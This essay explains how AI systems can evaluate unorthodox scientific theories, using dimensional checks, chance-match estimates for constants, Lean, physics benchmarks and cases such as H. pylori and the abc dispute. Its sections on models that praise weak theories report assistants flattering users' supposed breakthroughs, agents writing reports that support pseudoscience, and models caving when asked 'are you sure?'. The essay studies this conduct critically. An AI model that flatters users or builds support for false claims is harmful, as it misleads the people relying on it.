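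Direct evidence of review is more useful than a journal's reputation. Wicherts (2016), in *Peer Review Quality and Transparency of the Peer-Review Process in Open Access*, asked 231 authors about the journals that had published their work. These authors tended to rate reviews more highly at journals that were more open about how they reviewed papers, but openness was unrelated to impact factor. Some journals publish the reviewers' reports, which a language model can read to see whether anyone questioned the central argument.

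For the associates' three papers, a system could look for such reports, for an editor other than the founder, and for any article in the journal that criticises T. If it finds none of these, it should treat the papers much like the founder's seven preprints, which no journal has accepted. The preprints may never have been rejected by a journal either, so the lack of journal publication is not in itself evidence that T is wrong.

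## Checking a theory's claims directly

A system can also test the arguments in the founder's preprints, without knowing who wrote them or whether a journal accepted them.

### Definitions, units and algebra

A coined term is testable only if its definition eventually leads to something that people outside the theory can measure or calculate. Suppose the founder of Theory T defines "field depth" as the density of "binding flux", and binding flux as whatever flows out of regions with high field depth. These definitions form a loop, so no instrument can measure either quantity. If the founder instead defined field depth as the fraction by which a clock slows down, anyone with two good clocks could measure it. A language model can check for loops by listing the coined terms and noting which ones each definition uses.

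Both sides of a physical equation must also have the same units. If a preprint gives a force as F = 3mv, the equation is wrong as written, because the right side is a mass times a speed, in kg·m/s, while a force is in kg·m/s². The theory's founder could repair it by replacing the 3 with a constant k that has units of 1/s, but would then have to give k a value and explain how to measure it. This check can't catch a wrong numerical factor, since F = 3ma has the same units as the correct F = ma.

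A system can check a theory's algebra by writing a short program that puts random numbers into both sides of each step. One clear mismatch shows that the step is wrong, while many matches make an error unlikely. The system can also check whether the theory reduces to Newton's law of gravity in the everyday conditions where that law works.

### Predictions and measurements

A prediction is much stronger evidence if the theorist published it before anyone had the data, as Le Verrier did with Neptune. Many preprint servers keep dated versions, so a system can find the first version that contains the predicted value and compare its date with the date of the measurement. A theorist's own website is less useful because the theorist can edit old pages.

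*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) tests theories written by language models against later papers. The researchers generated theories from knowledge available up to June 2025, then compared their predictions with papers from the next six months. Among theories with predictions that the new papers could test, the papers supported 61% of predictions from theories based on retrieved literature and 34% from theories based only on the model's memory. A theory can score well by making safe predictions, so a system should also check what the existing theory predicted.

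Some claims can be checked without new data. If T implied that a spinning gyroscope loses a thousandth of its weight, experimenters would have noticed the effect long ago with ordinary laboratory balances. The founder could revise T to make the predicted effect too small to detect, but T would then have one fewer testable prediction.

### Formulas for the fine structure constant

Many fringe theories claim to derive the fine structure constant. Physicists have measured its inverse as about 137.035999, but no accepted theory predicts that number, so a formula that produces it looks like a discovery. *Determination of the Fine Structure Constant by π* lists several earlier attempts before presenting its own.

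| Formula | Value |
|---|---|
| (8π⁴/9) × (2⁴ × 5!/π⁵)^(1/4) | 137.036082 |
| 108π × (8/1843)^(1/6) | 137.035915 |
| 4π⁵/9 + 37/36 | 137.036527 |
| √(137² + π²) | 137.036016 |

All four formulas agree with the measured value to within one part in 100,000, but they contradict one another, so at most one could be exactly right. We can test whether such a match means anything by estimating how many formulas would match this closely by chance.

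Consider every product of this form, where φ is the golden ratio (about 1.618) and each exponent is a whole number from −10 to 10:

2^a × 3^b × π^c × e^d × φ^f

There are 21 choices for each of the five exponents, so there are 21⁵ = 4,084,101 formulas. Taking natural logarithms turns each product into a sum:

ln(formula) = 0.693a + 1.099b + 1.145c + d + 0.481f

Over all the formulas, each exponent averages zero and has a variance of (21² − 1)/12, or 36.67. The variance of the sum is therefore

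36.67 × (0.693² + 1.099² + 1.145² + 1² + 0.481²) = 155.1

and its standard deviation is the square root of that, 12.45. A sum of five independent parts roughly follows a bell curve. The logarithm of 137.036 is 4.920, only 0.395 standard deviations from the centre, where the formulas are densest:

density = 4,084,101 × (0.3989 ÷ 12.45) × e^(−0.395²/2) ≈ 121,000 formulas per unit of logarithm

A match to within one part in 100,000, in either direction, corresponds to a window 0.00002 wide, so the expected number of chance matches is 121,000 × 0.00002, or about 2.4.

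| Agreement required | Expected chance matches |
|---|---|
| 1 part in 1,000 | 242 |
| 1 part in 10,000 | 24 |
| 1 part in 100,000 | 2.4 |
| 1 part in 1,000,000 | 0.24 |

One real match for the inverse fine-structure constant is π⁴e²φ⁴/36, which equals 137.0366 and is off by about four parts in a million. The formula contains the square of π²/6, the sum of the infinite series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, so a founder could easily make it sound meaningful with several pages about infinite sums, natural growth and the golden ratio. But physicists know the constant to about 0.00000002, and the formula misses by 0.0006, so it is wrong as an exact law.

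How strongly a match supports the theory depends on how many formulas the founder tried. If the founder had chosen one formula from this family at random before looking at the constant, it would have had about a 1 in 1.7 million chance of matching to one part in 100,000, so a match would be strong evidence. But a founder who searched the whole family would have about a 91% chance of finding a match even if all the formulas were meaningless. The likelihood ratio of finding one is then at most 1 ÷ 0.91, or about 1.1, which makes it very weak evidence.

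Founders rarely report their failed attempts, and may not have counted them. A system can instead estimate how many formulas are at least as simple as the proposed one, and how many of those would match by chance. If it expects one or more chance matches, the proposed formula's match barely raises the odds that the theory is true.

*Surprises in numerical expressions of physical constants* (Amir, Lemeshko and Tokieda, 2016) makes a similar estimate for a one-paragraph paper from 1951, in which Friedrich Lenz noted that the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, then measured as 1836.12 ± 0.05, coincided with 6π⁵. Amir and colleagues combined three numbers from a list of 14 using two operations from a list of seven. The results covered about 86% of all three-digit numbers but only 1.2% of five-digit numbers such as 1836.1, so Lenz's match was mildly surprising. When they added more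 mathematical constants, the coverage of five-digit numbers rose to 42%. Later measurements showed that the two values differ, since the ratio is 1836.15267 and 6π⁵ is 1836.118.

Matching more digits doesn't necessarily make a formula more convincing, because the founder can add correction terms. In an example from the viXra experiment by Collins and colleagues, 360/φ² − 2/φ³ gives 137.0356, and adding 1/(3φ)⁵ gives 137.035999. In *The fine structure constant and numerical alchemy*, Dattoli (2010) built a formula from only π and 137 that matched the constant's experimental value to its last significant digit, and stated that the formula had no physical motivation.

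A simple formula can also come from a real theory. The law for the heat radiated by a perfectly black object contains the factor 40.8026…, which equals 2π⁵/15. Amir and colleagues point out that this factor follows from Planck's theory of radiation, so nobody had to search for a formula that fitted. A system should therefore look for the step in T's argument that makes its formula the only possible one.

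### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions. The author's reputation doesn't affect the result, so a checker is well suited to unread proofs written in private notation. Translating the proof into the checker's language used to take the most effort, but AI agents can now do much of this work.

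AI systems can also find their own proofs. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions two famous problems that AI agents have solved: the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow and the "dying percolation conjecture". Both solutions have computer-checked versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

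Lean checks the formal statement, which may differ from what the founder says in ordinary language. A file could name a theorem "T explains gravity" and prove only that 1 = 1. It could also assume T's main claim, which would make the proof valid but circular. A system should therefore use Lean to list the axioms the proof relies on, then read the definitions and the final statement. This is much less work than checking every step, and could settle some disputes over proofs that few people can follow.

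### How well models do physics

Physics has no equivalent of Lean that can check a whole theory, so a system usually has to rely on a model's own calculations. The best models are now very good at these. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The answers were hard-to-guess numbers, and the agents received no hints.

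| Agent's model | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without it (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra cost under $3 per problem. The researchers first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the model was right and the experts' solutions contained subtle errors. Checking each of T's preprints this way would therefore be cheap and often better than most human readers could manage.

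The models' mistakes also matter for checking T. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra wrongly rejected two solvable problems as impossible, so a model's conclusion that a derivation can't work needs checking too. Claude Opus 5.5 once used the starting values from a related paper instead of those in the question, and Gemini and GLM applied five-dimensional formulas to a four-dimensional problem. A model checking T could similarly use a standard formula where the founder had deliberately changed it.

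Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, tested this more directly by changing the conditions of published theories and asking models to work out the consequences. Without outside sources, five models solved between 19% and 74% of these problems completely. Four of the models completed more problems with tools, but still made conceptual errors and left out parts of the argument. A theory with new assumptions is probably harder to check than the standard calculations in *TheoPhysEval*.

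Automatic grading can make models look worse than they are. In Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, physicists reviewed answers by GPT-5.6 Sol that three benchmarks had marked wrong. They attributed only 4 of the 152 apparent errors to the model, and the rest to problems with the questions, reference answers or grading. In one case, a grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same number. A program that checked T could similarly mark a correct result wrong because of the founder's unusual notation.

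On another benchmark, HLE-Physics, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review. However, the physicists had dropped 86 of the 202 questions. They reviewed only questions on which every attempt had been marked wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answers that had been marked correct.

### Models that praise weak theories

A model may calculate correctly without checking whether the calculation answers the question. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim described such a case in *We are in the era of Science Slop* (December 2025). Steve Hsu had published a paper in Physics Letters B whose main idea came from GPT-5. The paper proposed a test of whether nonlinear modifications to quantum theory are compatible with special relativity. Oppenheim found that the test detected a different kind of modification, and that work from 1990 had already addressed the question.

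Gemini 3.0 called the paper a breakthrough, then reversed its opinion as soon as Oppenheim mentioned the earlier work. GPT-5.1 noticed that the paper contributed nothing new, but none of the models he tried noticed that the test didn't fit the theories under discussion. Hsu replied that the question still deserved a closer look and that the new conditions might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. Commenters on Peter Woit's blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* disagreed about whether "nonsense" was too harsh a word for the paper.

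Collins and colleagues asked a panel of models to write up an invented detection by the LIGO observatory, in which a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merged with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two models noticed that neutron stars can't be that heavy, and none noticed that LIGO couldn't have detected a system with such a large black hole. But the ordinary GPT-5.1 correctly described the link between the golden ratio and the fine structure constant as a coincidence. The models may have done better on that question because it has been discussed so often.

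Assistants can make much worse mistakes in conversations with enthusiastic users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real AI use, describes assistants that praised supposed breakthroughs in physics and mathematics with phrases such as "GENIUS" and "this is real", often 15 to 60 times in one conversation. Some users believed they had derived fundamental constants. They began uncertain and became more confident, and the assistants rarely suggested consulting an expert.

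AI agents will also write papers supporting fringe theories. *PseudoBench* (2026) gave seven agents 200 pseudoscientific claims, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine, and told them to write research reports supporting the claims. Six agents used GPT-5.4 and one used Claude Opus 4.7. They explicitly refused at most 4% of the tasks and took about 3.5 to 14 minutes per report.

The instructions explain part of this result. With a neutral prompt, one of the agents, Codex, rejected or substantially corrected the claim in 48.5% of its reports, up from 7%. The agents also stuck more closely to claims about physics than to claims about mathematics. The researchers suggest that a model can often refute a mathematical claim by calculation, whereas formulas and experimental language make a bad physics claim look scientific. They would make Theory T look more scientific too.

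Gostev's BullshitBench tests a simpler skill, rejecting questions that make no sense. Its second version has 100 questions, including 15 about physics and some about plausible-sounding frameworks that don't exist. According to the project page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, GPT-5.5's chat model clearly rejected 34 of the questions in May 2026, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that Claude models improved from late 2025 and came to reject more than 90%. One of the three models that grade the answers is a Claude model, which could favour Claude models' answers.

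More reasoning often didn't help. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) describes one line in GPT-5.4's reasoning that questioned the premise, followed by 20 paragraphs trying to solve the problem anyway. He guesses that training rewards models for completing tasks and seldom for declining them. All these results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the newest models may do better.

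### Asking for a useful check

The wording of a request can change a model's verdict. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which models changed 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?", and other research in which how much they deferred to users depended on whether the user asked a question or made a statement. A system should therefore check T's claim outside the conversation. It can remove the founder's name and the user's enthusiasm, state the claim neutrally, and ask a fresh copy of the model to find the first step that fails.

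The system can then plant an error in the derivation, such as a reversed sign, and repeat the request. If the model approves both versions, its approval has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it provides almost no evidence that the derivation is correct.

Models are less reliable at judging whether an idea is worthwhile. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a survey in which scientists judged AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Automated evaluators' judgments agreed only weakly with the scientists'. A system should give more weight to a model's finding that an equation is wrong than to its judgment that a theory is promising.

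### Correct derivations from false premises

Even a perfect checker can't tell whether a theory's starting assumptions describe the real world. Suppose a founder assumes that the Sun's gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square. For a planet in a circular orbit of radius r, with speed v and a constant k, the derivation is short:

v²/r = k/r³, so v = √k/r

orbital period = 2πr/v = 2πr²/√k

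The formula makes a planet's orbital period grow with the square of its distance from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so it should take about 27 years to complete an orbit, but it takes about 12. Only this observation shows that the assumption is false. The units work if k has the right ones, the algebra is correct, and Lean would accept the proof.

Physicists can also produce good explanations of things that don't exist. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) gives the examples of the neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light in 2011 and LK-99, a supposed room-temperature superconductor. Theorists proposed several plausible explanations for each before the experimental claims turned out to be wrong.

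If T passes all the internal checks but predicts effects too small for existing instruments to detect, a system can accurately say that the mathematics follows from the founder's assumptions and that no measurement yet supports them. The next step would be an experiment, which an AI system can suggest but can't replace by rereading the preprints.

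## Protecting sound unorthodox work

A theory that passes every internal check still needs someone outside its group of proponents to test it experimentally. When AI systems discount the theory, fewer people hear about it, so an outside test becomes less likely.

### The case against discounting

Every new idea starts with few authors, no citations and no independent support, so a good theory looks the same as a bad one in its first months on most of the signals described so far. Critics can fairly object that discounting such a theory penalises its author for being early.

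The penalty can also prolong itself. If physicists use an AI system that leaves out Theory T, they may never test it, and a year later the system will have the same reason to leave it out.

A shared filter also gives wrongly rejected work no second chance. If each journal wrongly rejects half of all sound unorthodox papers, and the journals decide independently, only one such paper in eight is rejected by three journals in a row. If all three journals used the same screening software, half would be. A few companies supply the models behind most AI answers, so a sound paper that one AI system wrongly dismisses could be dismissed by many others too.

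These are good arguments against filtering, and they show that discounting has a downside too. But they don't make agreement within a circle better evidence. A system that counted T's eleven documents as eleven confirmations would do the same for any unsound theory with eleven documents.

### Three claims that won acceptance

In 1979 the pathologist Robin Warren noticed curved bacteria in stomach biopsies at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia. Most doctors thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria and blamed ulcers on acid and stress. Warren and a young physician, Barry Marshall, examined 100 patients and found the bacteria in 58 of them, including all 13 with an ulcer of the duodenum, just below the stomach. An Australian conference rejected their abstract in 1983, but The Lancet printed two letters from them that year and a full paper in 1984.

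Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria, now called Helicobacter pylori, and developed an inflamed stomach. The experiment became famous, but it involved one person and produced no ulcer. Clinical trials provided much stronger evidence. In a trial of 100 patients that Marshall and colleagues published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 21% of patients who had lost the bacteria and 84% of those who still had them. An Austrian team led by Enno Hentschel gave patients either antibiotics or a placebo, and in 1993 reported relapse rates of 8% and 86%. The following year, a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

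Dan Shechtman's discovery of quasicrystals seemed to contradict a theorem. In April 1982, at the US National Bureau of Standards, he fired electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese, producing sharp spots with tenfold symmetry. Sharp spots were considered a sign of a crystal, and textbooks defined a crystal as a pattern of atoms that repeats at regular intervals. If such a pattern looks the same after 1/n of a full turn, then 2 × cos(360°/n) must be a whole number. That is true for n = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, but for n = 10 the result is 1.618.

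The theorem was correct, but crystallographers had wrongly assumed that only repeating patterns produce sharp spots. An AI system that checked Shechtman's claim against the textbooks of 1982 would probably have rejected it, as his colleagues did. His group leader asked him to leave the group, and the Journal of Applied Physics rejected his first paper on the alloy.

Physical Review Letters published a new version, with three co-authors, in November 1984. A few weeks later Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt, who had worked on the theory independently, showed in the same journal how atoms could be ordered without repeating. The chemist Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, argued that the spots came from several ordinary crystals grown together. By 1987 researchers had grown quasicrystals large enough for precise X-ray measurements, which provided evidence against his explanation. The International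 Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal in 1992.

Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, never appeared in a journal. He posted three preprints on arXiv in 2002 and 2003 and lectured on them in the United States. He built on Richard Hamilton's published methods, so specialists could follow the argument, and by 2006 three teams had written out the details.

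| Work | Independence at the start | Citations at the start | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulcer bacteria, 1983 | Two colleagues at one hospital | None | Letters in The Lancet, after a conference rejection |
| Quasicrystals, 1984 | Four co-authors | None | Physical Review Letters, after a journal rejection |
| Poincaré conjecture, 2002 | One author | None | Preprint only |
| Theory T | The founder and two associates | 90% from the circle | Preprints and the founder's journal |

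A system that looked only at independence and citations would have discounted all four. It couldn't have calculated a circle share for the first three, because they had no citations. But other laboratories soon found the stomach bacteria, and independent theorists were already working on quasicrystals. A system that repeated its assessment every few months would have stopped discounting these claims long before the official bodies changed their positions.

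### When official guidance was wrong

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization posted on Twitter that COVID-19 was not airborne. It believed that the virus spread mainly through large droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two. There was already evidence against this. On 10 March, 61 people had attended a choir practice in Skagit County, Washington, one of them with symptoms, and health officials later identified 53 confirmed or probable cases. Falling droplets could hardly have reached so many people in one evening.

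In July 2020 Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, backed by 239 scientists, for health authorities to recognise that COVID-19 could spread through the air. The WHO then acknowledged that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms, but it didn't plainly describe the virus as airborne on its public information page until December 2021.

Part of the problem was that many health authorities wrongly taught that only particles smaller than 5 micrometres stay in the air. *How did we get here* (Randall, Ewing and colleagues, 2021) traced this limit to a confusion between two thresholds. Particles below about 5 micrometres can reach deep into the lungs, but much larger ones, up to about 100 micrometres, can float long enough for someone to inhale them. Because the authorities shared the same mistake, their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed,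 just like agreement within a circle of writers who cite one another.

The scientists behind the appeal were a minority in public health, but they worked in many countries and drew on several kinds of evidence, from aerosol physics to outbreak investigations. A system that estimated the effective number of sources on each side would have taken them seriously, whereas deferring to official bodies would have led it to discount the correct view for more than a year.

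### Evidence of bias against novelty

A few studies have tried to measure how often good work suffers, which individual cases can't show. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, examined research articles published in 2001 across all fields. They called a paper novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave it a higher score if those journals were far apart in subject. About 11% of the papers were novel by this measure.

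Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most-cited 1% in the long run, but less likely in the first few years after publication. They also typically appeared in journals with lower impact factors than expected. A system that judged papers by early citations and venue would therefore undervalue some of the most influential ones. However, novelty here means an unusual combination of subjects, which doesn't have to contradict anyone's work.

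Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Eventually, 808 were published. The three journals had rejected the 14 most cited of these, 12 without peer review.

This is less bad than it sounds, because the journals accepted only about 6% of submissions, and roughly 92% of the papers that were later published had received a rejection. If the journals had chosen at random, they would still have had about a 31% chance (0.92¹⁴) of missing all 14. The editors and reviewers recognised ordinary quality better than chance, since the papers they rated higher tended to receive more citations, but they showed no ability to pick out the most influential papers.

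AI tools may slow the recognition of new work further. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, asked GPT-4o to suggest references for 10,000 papers. It produced 274,951 references and favoured highly cited work in every field they studied. Its suggestions suited the papers' topics about as well as the real references did, and included fewer self-citations.

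GPT-4o worked from memory in this study and is now an old model, so the result may not hold for current systems that search. A search tool that ranks papers partly by citations could have the same bias for a different reason. One benefit of the bias is that a founder's uncited preprints rarely surface in answers to topic queries, but sound papers with no citations rarely surface either.

### Mochizuki's claimed proof

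In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected mathematician at Kyoto University's Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS), posted four preprints in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The conjecture is about sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c. In 4 + 5 = 9, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30. In 5 + 27 = 32, d is also 30, but c is larger. The conjecture is that for any number ε above zero, c exceeds d^(1+ε) in only finitely many sums.

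Mochizuki's argument used inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he had developed alone and written in his own vocabulary. O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, argued that it was his responsibility to convince other mathematicians, not theirs to decipher his papers. Five years later, the proof was still unvalidated. Brian Conrad observed that only people in "Mochizuki's orbit" had vouched for it (Quanta Magazine, 2018). Frank Calegari wrote that other mathematicians were reluctant to call it wrong because they couldn't point to a definite error.

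That changed in 2018, after Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the papers with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. In *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018), Scholze and Stix concluded that there was no proof and that small changes would not rescue the strategy. They located the problem in Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. Mochizuki replied in *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)* (2018) that their objections were vague and lacked rigorous proofs.

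Mochizuki's own outline, *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), shows why so much depends on this step. The theory assigns a size h, called a height, to each of certain curves. It then claims that N times the height, for some large N, equals the height itself up to a limited error E. This would put a ceiling on h:

N × h ≤ h + E, so h ≤ E ÷ (N − 1)

Ordinarily, N × h is much larger than h. Mochizuki derives the two quantities from separate copies of the same number system, and the proof has to justify comparing them on one scale. In the comments on Woit's *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length, likens the use of separate copies to splitting a faulty line of code between two computers so that neither reports an error. Scholze and Stix in effect put both halves on one computer. Mochizuki rejects this reading, and his *Report on the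 Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025) treats the supposed contradiction as one of several mathematical misunderstandings.

The four papers appeared in 2021 in a journal that RIMS publishes and Mochizuki edits. Woit's *Latest on abc* called it unheard of for a major journal to publish an important proof while experts publicly maintained that it was flawed. According to Woit's *Why the Szpiro Conjecture is Still a Conjecture*, the editors knew of the objections but did not plan to release their answers. Honours have also come from close to the theory's proponents. ZEN University's *1st IUT innovator award winning paper decided* announced a prize of US$100,000 for a paper on IUT by Mochizuki, Hoshi, Ivan Fesenko and others.

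A detector of self-referential frameworks would probably flag IUT for its vocabulary, its venue and its small group of supporters, who are mainly in Kyoto and Nottingham according to Woit's *ABC is Still a Conjecture*. The fourth mark, a lack of outside review, no longer applies because independent experts have read the proof and identified the step they reject. Their review is far more informative than any of the other three marks.

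Kirti Joshi, who has developed his own version of the theory, takes a third position. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), he argues that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete, that Scholze and Stix are also wrong, and that his own work repairs the gap. His claim that the proof is incomplete deserves some weight because he wants a version of the theory to succeed. His claim to have repaired it needs someone else to confirm it, and Woit notes that both Mochizuki and Scholze disagree with him.

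### Why Lean has not settled the dispute

Proof checkers may be less suited to the dispute over IUT than their recent successes suggest, because mathematicians disagree about what the IUT argument is. AI can now do much of the work of translating proofs into Lean. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the theorem among major results that now have formal proofs. But mathematicians already understood and accepted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before it was formalized.

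In March 2026 ZEN University, an online university in Japan, announced Project LANA, which aims to verify IUT in Lean. According to ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026), the project's five core members include Hoshi, from Mochizuki's institute, and outsiders such as Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who had led the Lean verification of a difficult theorem for Scholze.

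LANA's interim report of 17 July 2026 reached no verdict. Many of LANA's members could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it, an inference that Scholze and Stix had rejected. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) explains that they could not tell whether there was a mathematical gap or whether they had failed to understand the theory. The project has ties to the circle through Hoshi and a university that also publicised the prize. Its failure to endorse the proof still carries some weight, because a group that could only endorse the proof would have done so.

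Mochizuki and his colleagues are also working on a formal version. His plan has five stages, beginning with the disputed step. In April 2026 the team was in the early, "skeletal" part of the first stage, and the code was not ready for public release. He considers the logic simple and values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it.

A successful formal proof of the conjecture would end the main controversy immediately, but a failed attempt might never end it. In the comments on Woit's post, the mathematician Timothy Chow points out that Mochizuki could always blame a failure on the people doing the translation or on Lean itself. Only a formal disproof of the conjecture would refute him, and Chow doubts that anyone believes one exists. An AI system should therefore not wait for a refutation in Lean.

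When a user asks whether anyone has proved the abc conjecture, the answer should include Mochizuki's claim because independent mathematicians have discussed it prominently. T lacks such independent discussion, so it doesn't belong in an answer about gravity. The answer about the abc conjecture should present Mochizuki's claim as disputed, name the disputed step and give the date of the latest formal check. It would be inaccurate to call the claim pseudoscience or to cite the 2021 publication as confirmation.

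### A physics paper by a composer

Brandon Yates had the opposite problem, since physicists objected to nothing in his paper. He composes music for an animated series and taught himself general relativity. According to Retraction Watch's *A composer published a paper on theoretical physics*, in January 2026 he watched online lectures by the physicist Eric Poisson and wrote a computer algebra program to study the rules for joining two spacetimes across a thin shell. He found a result he believed was new, and the International Journal of Geometric Methods in Modern Physics published it on 20 June. He says the reviewers asked only for small changes to the presentation.

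The next day a physicist complained to the journal that Yates seemed to have no formal scientific or technical education and had probably used AI to generate the paper. Yates replied that he had used AI for phrasing, typesetting and help with a verification script, and that exact symbolic calculations supported the mathematics. The journal found no evidence of improper use of AI, but its co-executive editor, Francesco Bajardi, called Yates's lack of affiliation and background "clearly suspicious".

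Poisson read the paper and saw no sign of major AI involvement. He described it as a straightforward exercise of no particular interest or novelty, with nothing objectionable in it. This assessment is about the physics, which the quoted complaint did not address.

Yates's paper has none of the four marks. It uses standard terms, applies an established theory and appeared in a journal he doesn't control, and an outside expert has read it. It isn't heterodox either. A system that judged authors by their credentials would still prefer Mochizuki's proof to Yates's calculation, although experts have rejected a central step of the proof and found nothing wrong with the calculation.

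Credentials can be useful before anyone reads a paper, but they matter much less afterwards. Suppose half of technical papers by professionals are correct, compared with one in twenty by amateurs, and that a correct paper is 100 times as likely as a flawed one to pass a careful check. Passing would raise the probability that a professional's paper is correct from 50% to 99%, and an amateur's from 5% to 84%. Passing a second, independent check of the same strength would put both above 99%.

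An answer about thin shells in general relativity could still leave Yates out, because his result adds little to the subject. A well-known professor's paper with the same content would deserve the same treatment.

### What a detector would lose

Even an accurate detector can wrongly flag sound work. For example, if 10 of 1,000 unvalidated theories are sound, a detector that flags 90% of the unsound theories and 20% of the sound ones would flag 891 unsound theories and 2 of the 10 sound ones.

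| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Unsound | 891 | 99 | 990 |
| Total | 893 | 107 | 1,000 |

Only 2 of the 893 flagged theories are sound, so 99.8% of the detector's flags are correct. A developer could truthfully advertise that figure while the system removed a fifth of all the sound work. Since 99% of the theories are unsound, a detector that flagged every theory would be right 99% of the time. Developers should therefore also report what share of sound theories a detector flags.

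Most of the theories it doesn't flag are still wrong. Eight of the 107 are sound, or 7.5%, compared with 1% at the start, so the lack of a flag is a reason to examine a theory more closely but not to believe it.

The detector removes about 446 unsound theories for every sound one, so filtering is worthwhile only if losing one sound theory does less harm than showing 446 unsound ones. That may be true for formulas that claim to explain the fine structure constant, but it probably isn't for a cure for ulcers. Discounting reduces the harm of wrongly flagging a sound theory, because a flagged theory can still appear in answers to name queries.

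In a second stage, a model could check the flagged theories and recover some of the losses. Even at $100 each, checking all 893 would cost under $90,000. If the check passed the 2 sound theories and 1% of the other 891, about 11 would remain, few enough for an expert to read. The 1% is optimistic for physics, since a consistent theory with a false premise would also pass, but it is more realistic for mathematics.

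All these rates are invented, and nobody knows the real share of sound theories. The 20% would fall mostly on authors who work alone, publish in obscure places or belong to very young fields, as false alarms in journal screening do.

### Lists of vindicated outsiders

Founders often compare themselves to Marshall or Shechtman, whose colleagues also dismissed them at first. Such comparisons suffer from survivorship bias, because people remember the rejected ideas that succeeded and forget the far larger number that failed. Suppose experts initially rejected all 10 of the sound theories in the example and 980 of the 990 unsound ones. A book about the sound theories would contain ten stories of unjust rejection. Yet the likelihood ratio of rejection would be

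1 ÷ (980/990) = 1.01

which raises the probability that a rejected theory is sound only from 1% to 1.01%.

Survivorship bias also hides sound theories that everyone ignored and nobody rediscovered, so the famous cases can't show that good ideas are always accepted eventually. These cases may overstate how often outsiders are right and understate how much sound work disappears.

The famous cases are also less similar to T than founders suggest. Marshall, Warren and Shechtman worked at established institutions, and a leading journal published Shechtman's first observation within about two and a half years of his making it. Like many founders, they had trouble with colleagues early on, but they often acted differently afterward.

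### How heterodox work exposes itself to tests

Sound unorthodox work contradicts the prevailing view but gives outsiders a fair chance to show that it is wrong. Marshall's theory that bacteria cause ulcers implied that ulcers should stop returning once the bacteria were gone. If the 1988 trial had found equal relapse rates in patients cleared of the bacteria and patients still infected, it would have been strong evidence against the theory. A system can check whether a founder's papers state a measurement, a predicted value that differs from the existing theory's, and a result that would make the founder give up the claim. A language model can easily write a list of vague predictions, so the number of predictions matters less than whether any of them could fail.

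Engagement with critics is harder to judge. Mochizuki has answered Scholze and Stix at length, so a system that only counted replies would rate him highly. But Scholze reviewed the published papers and found that they had not addressed his concerns. In a productive exchange, the author usually corrects a step or narrows a claim, or both sides agree on an experiment that would decide the matter, as the X-ray measurements helped to do for quasicrystals. A system could compare successive versions of a preprint to see whether the disputed section has changed.

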